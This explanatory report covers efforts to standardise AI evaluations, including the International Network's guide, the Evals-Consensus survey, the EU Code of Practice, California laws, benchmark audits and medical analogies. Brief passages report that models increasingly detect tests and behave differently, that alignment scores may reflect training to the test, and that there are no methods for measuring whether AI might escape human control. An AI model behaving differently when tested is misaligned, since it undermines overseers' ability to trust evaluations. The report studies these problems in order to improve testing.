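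CAISI, the part of NIST that wrote the benchmark draft, had never had the power to impose standards when the Commerce Department gave it that name in June 2025. Even so, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards". Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, see a wider pattern in which people invoke evaluations as if they were standards. This suggests that experts deliberated and reached a consensus, when the companies that sell AI often play a key role in designing the evaluations.

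ISO and the IEC have a process for agreeing on standards, but it usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and risk reviews. Auditors can certify a company against it, but a certified company could still test its models badly. A 2022 specification from the same committee covers how to measure programs that sort things into categories, such as spam filters, but it is little help with free-text answers or agents.

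Standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC can carry more legal force. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised, the law presumes that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the two bodies for standards to support the EU's AI Act, due in April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the rules the standards were meant to support. The request covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the standards would not have specified how to test a general-purpose language model even if they had been on time.

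Groups that need fewer people's consent publish faster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, mostly writes down what its members already do. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledged that there was little scientific consensus. Firms that start from their existing practices can agree quickly, but they are unlikely to adopt one that none of them follows.

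The EvalEval Coalition, an open group of researchers, releases tools and data, including Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, without first seeking agreement, and waits to see whether evaluators use them. The International Network, whose ten members all have government backing, is somewhere in between. It went from a meeting in December 2025 to a finished guide in July 2026, which is fast for governments, but the guide doesn't bind any of its members.

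### What the Network agreed in San Diego

That meeting took place in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference. Afterwards, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the UK would coordinate the group under its new name. The Network published its conclusions on 12 February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

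UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement and five open questions. Three of the agreed points are straightforward. Evaluators should describe each evaluation separately in a report, write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. The other five each have an open question underneath them:

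| What members agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|
| Decide what an evaluation is for before running it | Whether it needs a risk model |
| Check the quality of results even when resources are limited | Which measures to put first when money, people and time run short |
| Explain methods well enough for others to replicate the results | What to keep back for safety |
| Report templates help | How flexible a template should be |
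| Test under realistic conditions, with realistic scaffolds | How to test whole AI systems and not only models |

A risk model is a theory of how the thing an evaluator measures could lead to real harm. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model makes fraud easier. A fraudster has to find victims, win their trust and move the money without being caught. If most fraudsters fail at moving the money, a high score for persuasive emails is weak evidence of danger, and an institute using a risk model would test something else. But members could not agree that every evaluation needs a risk model, because some evaluations, such as running a public benchmark to compare models, aren't about risk.

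A group including experts from the EU's AI Office has suggested a way to set priorities. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises their article in *Science*, which proposes that an evaluator first check that a test suits the purpose and is necessary, and then weigh its burden against its effectiveness. A month-long study with human volunteers may suit the purpose but be unnecessary if a cheap benchmark has already shown that the model can't do the basics. Even with these steps, someone has to judge how much burden is too much.

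Existing templates show why members disagreed about flexibility. STREAM can include specific questions because its scope is narrow, while Every Eval Ever accepts almost any evaluation because most of its fields are optional. A template for all third-party evaluators would have to either leave out some detail or exclude some evaluations.

UK AISI reports that members were still raising difficulties with evaluating agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

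### The Evals-Consensus survey

The Network's conclusions come from ten governments. A separate project, Evals-Consensus, tried to find out what a broader group of people thinks. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, its head of methodology, David Manheim, discusses the faults he sees in current testing, including unclear reporting, training to the test, and models that change their behaviour when they detect a test.

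Evals-Consensus used the Delphi method, in which participants rate a list of statements privately, see the spread of everyone's ratings, and then rate the statements again. This lets people change their minds without having to give way to a senior colleague in a meeting. The project ran two rounds with 121 people in four groups, who reached consensus on 27 of 32 practices. The organisers had preregistered the protocol, so they could not quietly relax the rules for consensus after seeing the votes.

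Those rules determine how impressive 27 out of 32 is. Many Delphi studies count a statement as agreed if about 75% of participants endorse it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, was much stricter. It required at least 90% of the answers on its five-point scales to be within one point of the median (the middle answer), and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

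Here are invented ratings of one practice by 121 people:

| Rating | People |
|---|---|
| 5, essential | 50 |
| 4, important | 45 |
| 3, neutral | 16 |
| 2, unimportant | 7 |
| 1, harmful | 3 |

The practice reaches consensus under the 75% rule, because 95 people (79%) rated it 4 or 5. The median is 4, and 111 people (92%) are within a point of it, so the practice passes the first half of the stricter rule. It fails the second half because only 45 people (37%) chose exactly 4. The stricter rule requires people to agree on how important a practice is, not just that it is a good idea. The looser rule seems reasonable for a list of recommended practices, but it can't show whether people would give up money or time to follow a recommendation.

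Some of the agreement was probably there from the start. Reuel and colleagues reviewed published guidance on evaluation and used the resulting list of practices in a Delphi survey then under way, apparently this one. They acknowledge that their review favoured highly cited work and may under-represent newer ideas. Practices already popular in the literature are likely to be popular in a survey too. Evals-Consensus also let people volunteer to participate, which would attract those who already care about careful testing more than those who doubt the value of most evaluation guidance.

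The contested practices included external checks, data splits and holdouts, and piloting with baseline calibration. In an external check, someone outside the team reviews the plan or the items before the evaluator collects any data. Splits and holdouts keep some items out of the tuning. Piloting with baseline calibration means trying the test on a small scale and measuring how a known reference, such as human experts or an older model, performs on it, so that the scores can be interpreted.

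The survey interprets the disagreement as partly due to incentives, with each group's answers reflecting the burden the practice would place on it. This explanation best fits the disagreement over external checks. A check before the run delays a developer's release and gives an outsider some influence over it, while an evaluator who sells reviews would gain business.

Incentives are a plausible explanation for the disagreement over external checks, but statistics and budgets explain the disagreements over holding back test items and piloting at least as well. Holding back items makes scores on a small benchmark less precise, so a statistician with nothing to gain could reasonably object. Piloting is hardest to afford on a small budget, so academics might resist it as much as companies do. Even on external checks, a developer who says the checks would cause delays may be right.

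AI Evaluation Digest reports that the project then published its guidance with a public statement, which individuals and organisations around the world have signed. The guidance covers how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. Signing shows support, but nobody checks whether the signatories' own evaluations follow the guidance.

### What European law requires

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to use standardised protocols to evaluate general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". Systemic risk means, roughly, the potential to cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

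The duty took effect in August 2025, when no formal European standard for testing these models existed. To fill the gap, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice over about ten months, with comments from roughly a thousand participants. Until formal standards arrive, a company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

The Code's chapter on safety requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is true of the test as the evaluator ran it and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. Singapore's first GSM8K score in the Network's 2024 pilot lacked internal validity because of a fault in how answers were extracted. Requiring all three is better than requiring reproducibility alone, since even the lenient judge's scores in the Network's multilingual exercise could have been reproducible.

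The Code doesn't set a minimum number of items, a maximum margin of error, or an acceptable gap between two laboratories' scores, but it does require developers to use up-to-date elicitation methods that match what a realistic attacker could manage. It treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra. Developers must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched properly and found nobody qualified.

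Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that they have another adequate way of complying.

The Commission is responsible for enforcement. From August 2026 the Act lets it demand documents, test models directly or through experts it appoints, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has also appointed the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, which can alert it to risky models and advise it on how to evaluate them.

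In practice, "reproducible" will mean whatever the Commission and its experts accept, and four months is too short to tell how strict they will be. Outsiders may not find out much either, because developers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. The Code could therefore improve what regulators know about a model without making published scores easier to compare.

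### How American practice differs

Executives of six AI companies signed a document in September 2026 that signalled there would be no federal regulation for now, NPR reported, and outside evaluators still have no uniform set of rules. Most of the binding law on evaluation comes from the states, especially California.

A California law from 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to describe how they take account of national standards, international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. The developer decides what the framework contains, but the requirement gives voluntary documents some indirect force, since a company that ignores NIST's guidance would still have to describe how it takes account of standards. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ has to meet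 the EU's testing duties but falls below California's threshold.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and whether the state, which now had standards for auditors, should also define an adequate AI audit.

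The EU imposes duties on developers about how they test their models. California mostly requires developers to disclose what they do, and has begun to regulate the people who check them. Neither has set a testing protocol, so two developers could obey both sets of laws and publish scores that nobody can compare.

Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing the Finnish foreign ministry.

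### Converging documents

The evidence for convergence is that organisations increasingly draw on one another's documents. The Network built its guide on NIST's draft. Canada, France, Singapore and the EU's AI Office have written a linked series of posts on the same subject, including ISED's advice on disclosure. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Network's guide for the country's own evaluators as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. Evaluators in Canberra and Ottawa now use words such as "elicitation" in the same way, so they can disagree about a test without first settling what the words mean.

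This is progress, but counting documents exaggerates it because some share a source. Guidance from Australia and from the Network, for example, amounts to one opinion, not two. Documents with a shared source also share its gaps, so everyone who adopts the Network's guide will lack detailed advice on choosing a scaffold. Shared errors in scores cause the same problem.

New groups also keep forming. Some overlap for no good reason, as with the eight or more reporting formats, but others exist because different fields need different tests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has set up a working group to compare biological evaluations across organisations and countries, which few people who write general guidance could do. NTI (2026) rules out exchanging benchmark content, evaluation data, source code or non-public system settings. This is a sensible precaution against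 leaks, and members possibly could not have taken part on any other terms. The group can therefore agree on what to measure and how, but its members cannot use it to work out why two organisations' scores differ, which the institutes were able to do with GSM8K.

Evaluators seem to agree most readily on standards that require the least of them. The Network's members all think that an evaluation needs a purpose, but they still disagree about what to disclose. Participants in Evals-Consensus could not agree on whether an outsider should check a test before it starts. The EU's Code names three qualities that every evaluation needs but sets no thresholds for them.

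The pattern has exceptions. The Network agreed that uncertainty estimates are critical, although they can show that a developer's lead is within the margin of error. The Code requires outside testing of the riskiest models, with two exemptions, although developers might have been expected to resist this. Agreeing on basics is also useful when many evaluators neglect them, as Bean and colleagues found with uncertainty estimates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evaluations of models' capabilities as almost ubiquitous but says that their rigour varies greatly.

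Organisations disagree partly because the stakes are high, but also because sometimes nobody knows the answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims when companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could check.

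When developers can't agree on disclosure because it would harm their interests, a regulator can impose a rule, as the EU has partly done. But if researchers don't yet know how to measure something, a rule would fix a method before anyone had shown that it works. For loss of control, it would probably be more useful for several groups to try different methods and publish their evidence than to set a standard early.

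### Minimum standards that become targets

Most of these documents set minimum requirements in the hope of improving careless evaluators' work without changing what careful evaluators do. The risk is that everyone will aim only to meet those requirements.

Take five invented evaluators who spend different numbers of days on each test. A new standard calls for at least 10.

| Evaluator | Before | Weak ones improve, strong ones carry on | Everyone settles at 10 | Weak ones ignore it, strong ones cut back |
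|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 9.8 | 13 | 10 | 6.8 |

If every organisation settles at 10 days, the average test length barely changes but the longest test is half as long. That matters most for dangerous abilities, which a shorter test is more likely to miss. The outcome in the last column is worse than having no standard. It can happen only under a voluntary standard, which A, B and C are free to ignore, and most current standards are voluntary.

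Which column comes true depends largely on what customers and the public can see. If evaluators report only that they met the minimum conditions, E's 20 days look the same as D's 10, and a developer has no reason to pay or wait for the extra days. If evaluators have to report the number of days, E's extra work is visible and may win it some business. A minimum standard is therefore safer when evaluators must also report what they did.

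The wording of a standard matters too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) sharply criticises AEF-1, the set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In one made-up case, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to match the ones he gave up.

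Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, that its rules on family and friends are lenient, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator with such ties could truthfully claim to meet the standard, and readers might trust the result more than if no standard existed.

Bak-Coleman is a critic of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, and the case is deliberately extreme. But most of these gaps look fixable. The Forum could ask about jobs in the past few years and any current offers, and require donors to disclose their holdings. The evaluator's hope of future access, also on Bak-Coleman's list, is a harder problem because disclosure doesn't remove it.

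## Evidence on whether standards raise evaluation quality

Nobody appears to have run a study that could settle whether a minimum standard for evaluating language models improves the work of careless evaluators or lets careful ones slacken. The available evidence comes from audits of benchmarks, an index of how much developers disclose, and much better studies from medicine.

### What would count as evidence

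Evaluators who adopt the same procedure will usually agree more, even if their evaluations are no better, so agreement can't show whether a standard raised quality. A useful study needs to measure quality independently of agreement, before and after adoption, and compare adopters with evaluators who did not adopt the standard.

Suppose researchers train models to hide particular skills, send the models to evaluators, and count how often each evaluator finds the hidden skill. Half the evaluators then adopt a new standard, and the researchers repeat the exercise a year later.

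| Evaluators | Found the skill, before | Found the skill, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the standard | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Did not adopt it | 40% | 55% | +15 |

The best estimate of the standard's effect is 5 points, the difference between the adopters' 20-point improvement and the non-adopters' 15-point improvement. The adopters' improvement alone would overstate the effect because non-adopters also improved during the year. The 15-point gap between the groups afterwards would overstate it too, because the adopters started 10 points ahead.

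In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written under an agreement with NIST, Lane (2026) recommends this kind of comparison. Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring what standards achieve. Earlier work on standards of any kind is mostly descriptive, partly because people tend to treat publishing a standard as the goal.

### From inputs to goals

Lane's proposal borrows a method from the evaluation of aid and education programmes. The people behind a standard write down how they expect their resources to lead to the intended result, and collect data at each step. Lane doesn't apply this method to a standard for testing language models, but the International Network's July 2026 guide is a convenient case.

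| Step | Meaning | What someone could measure for the Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Resources the authors draw on | Staff days from each member, and earlier guidance such as NIST's draft |
| Activities | Drafting and consulting | How many comments from outside evaluators changed the text |
| Outputs | The published document | The guide itself, and national versions such as Australia's |
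| Outcomes | Adoption and its first effects | The share of evaluations that report scores only on items kept out of the tuning |
| Goals | What the standard is for | How often evaluators find hidden skills, and how well scores predict results on real users' work |

The inputs, activities and outputs are easy to count, but Lane warns that counting them does not measure impact. Adoption is harder to measure. Lane suggests tracking downloads and citations, running surveys, and reading published work to see whether it follows the standard. Reading is slow but much more informative, since an evaluator can download a guide, cite it and still tune a model on the test items.

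Lane's goals, innovation and trust, need changing for judging evaluation quality. People might trust evaluations more simply because the scores agree, even if all the scores were wrong. Lane's report also says at one point that consensus standards "inevitably increase innovation", which its proposed method is supposed to test.

Self-selection is a serious obstacle, because evaluators who volunteer to follow a standard were probably more careful already. Researchers could avoid this by offering hands-on help with the guide to a randomly chosen half of evaluators and to the rest a year later. But the field is small. If 30 evaluators took part and their success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be 20 × √(2/15), or about 7.3 points, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more. Measuring each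 evaluator's improvement, or randomising individual evaluations instead of whole organisations, would help the study detect smaller effects.

The guide is also public, so the comparison group may already have read it. Lane notes that the alternative to a standard can be a different standard, and for evaluation, comparing two standards may be the only option left.

Any benefits of a standard may also take years to appear. Lane cites agricultural research, where returns most often took 11 to 20 years, though AI's faster pace might shorten this. If an evaluation standard took even three years to show results, it would be judged on models that were no longer widely used.

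### What audits of benchmarks have found

Without such a study, the next best approach is to measure benchmark quality directly. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 widely used benchmarks, 16 of them for general-purpose models such as language models, against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two team members separately scored each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 on each criterion, then agreed on a final score. They treated an average of 10 as reasonably good.

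The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.7 for maintenance and only 6.1 for implementation, which covers things like working code and protection against contamination. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and four had a script for only some of the results. Fourteen neither repeated their tests on the same model nor reported any uncertainty. MMLU got the lowest overall score, 5.5, compared with 11.0 for GPQA, yet developers were reporting results on both at launch without mentioning the difference in quality scores.

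BetterBench does not assess construct validity, because judging it takes experts in each subject. GPQA's score of 11.0 therefore shows that its creators built and documented it well, but gives little evidence about whether the benchmark measures scientific ability.

Bean and colleagues reviewed the validity of the benchmarks in 445 papers. They found these by searching 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 by keyword, discarding irrelevant ones with a language model, and checking the rest by hand. Most of the 445 papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 27.0% used at least some items chosen because they were easy to get, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only about a third compared their benchmark with others on the same subject.

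Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied benchmarks using model scores rather than the claims in benchmark papers. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. Two benchmarks that measure bias should rank the models in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from a reasoning benchmark's ranking.

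Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Some of this may not indicate a problem, since "safety" covers many separate things, and a model that is generally better will do better on most tests of ability.

The study estimated how strongly agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was associated with sharing a concept and with sharing a format. The formats were multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, and marking by another language model. The weight on format was twice that on concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the comparison was only between tests marked by a language model and all others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. Two benchmarks that seem to confirm each other may therefore agree only because they have the same kind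 of grader.

A newer audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in 34,285 individual tasks from 168 benchmarks, taken from recent model launches and a 2025 conference. The audit reported that 25.7% of the tasks had a major fault, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable as written. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and about 42% in both medicine and safety.

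The reliability of the 25.7% figure depends on the auditing software. On three agent benchmarks for which other people had compiled lists of known faults, the software (running on an older Claude model) reported 24, 28 and 27 faults, while the lists had 21, 24 and 12. If it over-reports at the same rate everywhere, the true share of broken tasks would be between 11% and 22%. This estimate is rough because the lists are incomplete and cover a narrow range of tests, but even the lower figure means about one task in nine is broken.

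The audit software can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examines audits that slightly alter a benchmark's questions to see whether scores hold up, and argues that an audit's conclusion can result from bugs in its own code. The published numbers would look normal, and readers consult an audit because they can't check the benchmark themselves. If everyone adopted one auditing tool, they would also share its flaws.

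### No trend that anyone can show

None of these audits shows whether benchmarks are getting better. In the BetterBench sample, 10 of 24 benchmarks (42%) repeated their tests or reported uncertainty, while Bean and colleagues found statistical comparisons in only 16.0% of papers. The difference is not evidence of a decline, because BetterBench chose famous benchmarks, Bean and colleagues reviewed whatever leading conferences had published, and the two audits asked slightly different questions about overlapping years. Bean and colleagues also count by year how many papers discuss validity, but they draw no trend from the counts.

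A proper answer would require the same reviewers to apply the same questions to papers from, say, 2023 and 2026, with the dates hidden. Desai and colleagues split their models into those released before and after October 2024 and got similar results for both groups. This suggests the problems they found aren't confined to older models, but both groups were tested on the same benchmarks, so the comparison can't show whether newer benchmarks are better.

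*Frontier Lag*, an audit of 18,574 academic papers that tested language models, measured a different aspect of quality, how far the tested models were behind the best publicly available one. The median paper's models trailed by 10.45 points on a capability index from Epoch AI, more than the 7.9 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Over the same period, papers became more likely to describe their conclusions as being about "AI" in general.

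Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing, so the audit had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was just 3.52 points. Either the estimates inflate the gap or researchers who record the date also tend to use newer models. The audit measures how far the tested models trailed the best ones, and a study of an old model can still be accurate about that model. But a doctor who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis is misinformed if the study tested a model two years out of date.

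### Whether disclosure lasts without an obligation

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, comes closest to a record over time. It scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering topics such as training data, testing and use.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public sources | Original 100 |
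| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' searches for 6 | Rewritten |

The rise in 2024 partly reflects companies publishing information they had not disclosed before. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, and all eight developers in both editions improved. But the researchers had also changed how they collected the information, and asking a company 100 direct questions will turn up more than searching its website.

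The 2025 fall in the average score is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition made several indicators stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. Newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14, also lowered the average.

But the change of method probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, list falls of 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic and 6 for Google, but 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Harder questions alone would be unlikely to lower companies' scores so unevenly. Mistral's score may have been lower because the researchers had to collect its information themselves, but they had to do the same for Anthropic. The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs published the computing power,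 energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Voluntary disclosure can rise quickly when someone asks for it and fall again within two years. IBM scored 95 in 2025, which shows that companies can meet nearly all the indicators and suggests that most others chose not to. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish test results without enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

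Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. The difference can't be credited to the Code, because companies that are already fairly open have less to lose by signing.

Public scrutiny has changed AI products at least once. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2018 audit that found face recognition systems from three companies worked much worse for some demographic groups than others. A follow-up found that those companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies left out of the original audit still had gaps about as large as the first three had started with. The sample is only five systems, and the audited companies knew exactly which test they would face again, but the rough comparison with the two unaudited companies makes it less likely that the whole industry was simply improving.

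### What a reporting standard did for medical trials

Medicine has more experience with such standards. In 1996 a group of researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Many journals endorsed it and others didn't, so later researchers could compare the two groups.

*Does Use of the CONSORT Statement Impact the Completeness of Reporting of Randomised Controlled Trials Published in Medical Journals?* (Turner, Shamseer, Altman and colleagues, 2012) is a Cochrane review of 50 studies covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. These trials were about 1.8 times as likely to report how staff were kept from knowing which treatment the next patient would get, and about 1.6 times as likely to report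 how the random order was generated. Reporting in the endorsing journals was still often incomplete. The studies did not randomise journals, so the differences may reflect better journals being quicker to endorse CONSORT.

The review measured how well researchers reported their trials, not how well they ran them. Researchers can describe a poor trial well, just as a developer could meet STREAM's criteria with a poor test.

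*Evolution of Poor Reporting and Inadequate Methods Over Time in 20 920 Randomised Controlled Trials Included in Cochrane Reviews* (Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to an answer. Between the late 1980s and 2011–14, the share of trials that did not explain how they generated the random order fell from 69.1% to 31.2%. Among trials that did explain it, the share using an inadequate method fell from 14.8% to 4.6%. So conduct seems to have improved along with reporting. But the study has no comparison group, and over those decades trials also came under stricter regulation, began to be publicly registered and had better-trained statisticians. CONSORT may have helped by making researchers embarrassed to report a bad method, but the data can't separate its effect from the effects of these other changes.

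Two randomised experiments suggest that a checklist's effect depends on how people use it. In *Impact of an Online Writing Aid Tool for Writing a Randomized Trial Report*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) asked 41 students to write up parts of a trial and gave each of them a CONSORT-based tool for a random half of the sections. Those sections scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, against 5.0 for the rest. In *Impact of a Web-based Tool (WebCONSORT) to Improve the Reporting of Randomised Trials*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) tried a similar idea at 46 journals by sending authors to a website when they revised their papers. The website produced no clear improvement, though by that stage the trials were over and the papers mostly written.

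Endorsing a standard without enforcing it is weaker still. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals that endorse CONSORT, comparing the reported outcomes with those the researchers had said in advance they would measure. Fifty-eight trials had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

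### What proficiency testing did for laboratories

Clinical laboratories have an advantage over evaluators of language models because they can often determine the true value of what they measure. The HbA1c blood test shows a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In 1993 a large American trial showed that patients with type 1 diabetes who kept this average low had fewer complications. Doctors wanted to apply the trial's targets, but laboratories used methods that gave different readings for the same blood.

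An American programme began in 1996 to standardise haemoglobin A1c tests against the results of the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial. It set up reference laboratories, certified the manufacturers of testing equipment, and used proficiency tests to score laboratories against the reference value. *Status of Hemoglobin A1c Measurement and Goals for Improvement* (Little, Rohlfing and Sacks, 2011) reports that nearly all participating laboratories came to use certified methods and that the spread of results shrank. The organisers could therefore tighten the pass mark from within 15% of the reference value in 2007 to within 6% several years later.

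This is good evidence that standardisation can improve accuracy as well as agreement, because the organisers compared results with a reference value rather than with the laboratories' average. The before-and-after record has no comparison group, and the equipment was improving anyway, but it seems unlikely that better equipment alone would have made different manufacturers' machines agree with a 1993 trial.

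A well-known weakness of proficiency testing is that laboratories know when they are being tested. In *Crisis in Drug Testing*, Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) disguised prepared urine samples as ordinary patients' samples and sent them through drug treatment centres to 13 laboratories. Error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

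This problem also affects language model evaluation, where an evaluator may work harder on a joint test than on its everyday evaluations and the model may also behave differently. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The laboratories' remedy was to disguise the samples. Evaluators could similarly mix test tasks into realistic work, but a model, unlike a blood sample, can look for clues that it is being tested.

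### What carries over to AI

The results on reporting probably carry over best to AI. Readers can check a model report against a checklist as easily as they can check a trial report, and the Cochrane review suggests that people leave out less when an editor expects them to follow a checklist. But AI developers publish model reports on their own websites, so no journal editor can reject an incomplete one. The nearest equivalents to an editor are regulators, and customers who refuse to buy without the information on the checklist.

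The HbA1c programme applies less well to language models, because it relied on a reference value and a trial linking that value to patients' health, and evaluators have neither. They can create a small-scale reference value by planting skills in models. Few studies, however, follow models into real use and check whether higher scores led to better work, which is what an equivalent of the trial would require.

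The biggest difference from laboratory medicine and clinical trials is that language model benchmarks go out of date quickly. Blood chemistry was the same in 2014 as in 1996, so a laboratory's improvements accumulated for years. CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, came out in 1996 and has stayed in use through revisions in 2001, 2010 and 2025, because random allocation has not changed. OpenAI stopped recommending the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release.

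A standard that falls out of date can be worse than none. Suppose the hypothetical evaluators introduced earlier, whose separate methods were off by 3.7 points on average, adopt a common procedure. They now agree perfectly but share an error of 2 points, which grows by 2 points a year as models outgrow the test and developers learn it. Had they kept working separately, they would have updated their methods and stayed at 3.7. If revisions every T years bring the shared error back to 2 points, its average is 2 + T, so the standard is an improvement only if it is revised at least every 1.7 years.

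### How a standard can make evaluation worse, and the replies

That example combines shared error with lock-in, which happens when people keep using a standard because everyone else does. Bengio and colleagues write that governments face a general dilemma, since acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave society exposed.

BBQ, a test of social bias, is an example of lock-in. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models. Its questions describe a situation and ask something the text doesn't settle, such as which of two gym-goers is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Even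 if every company reported BBQ accuracy faithfully, customers would learn little about bias beyond what a reasoning test would show.

This doesn't prove that standardising made matters worse, because without a customary test some companies might have reported nothing on bias at all. But a company can now point to that test when someone asks whether it has checked for bias.

Checklists can also create false confidence. BetterBench weights all 46 criteria equally, so naming a contact person counts as much as reporting statistical uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the score by meeting the easy criteria first, but argue that such a benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is true if the easy criteria take no time, but a small team that spends its last week tidying documentation may not get round to checking the answer key, and a respectable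 score makes others less likely to check it.

Standards can also lead evaluators to favour tasks that are easy to mark. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks already relied at least partly on exact matching. Wang and colleagues found three times as many major faults in safety tasks as in mathematics, largely because safety answers need judgement to mark. A standard that capped the rate of faulty items would be reasonable, but it would also push evaluators towards testing mathematics. Separate limits for each subject would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how many faults to tolerate in a safety test.

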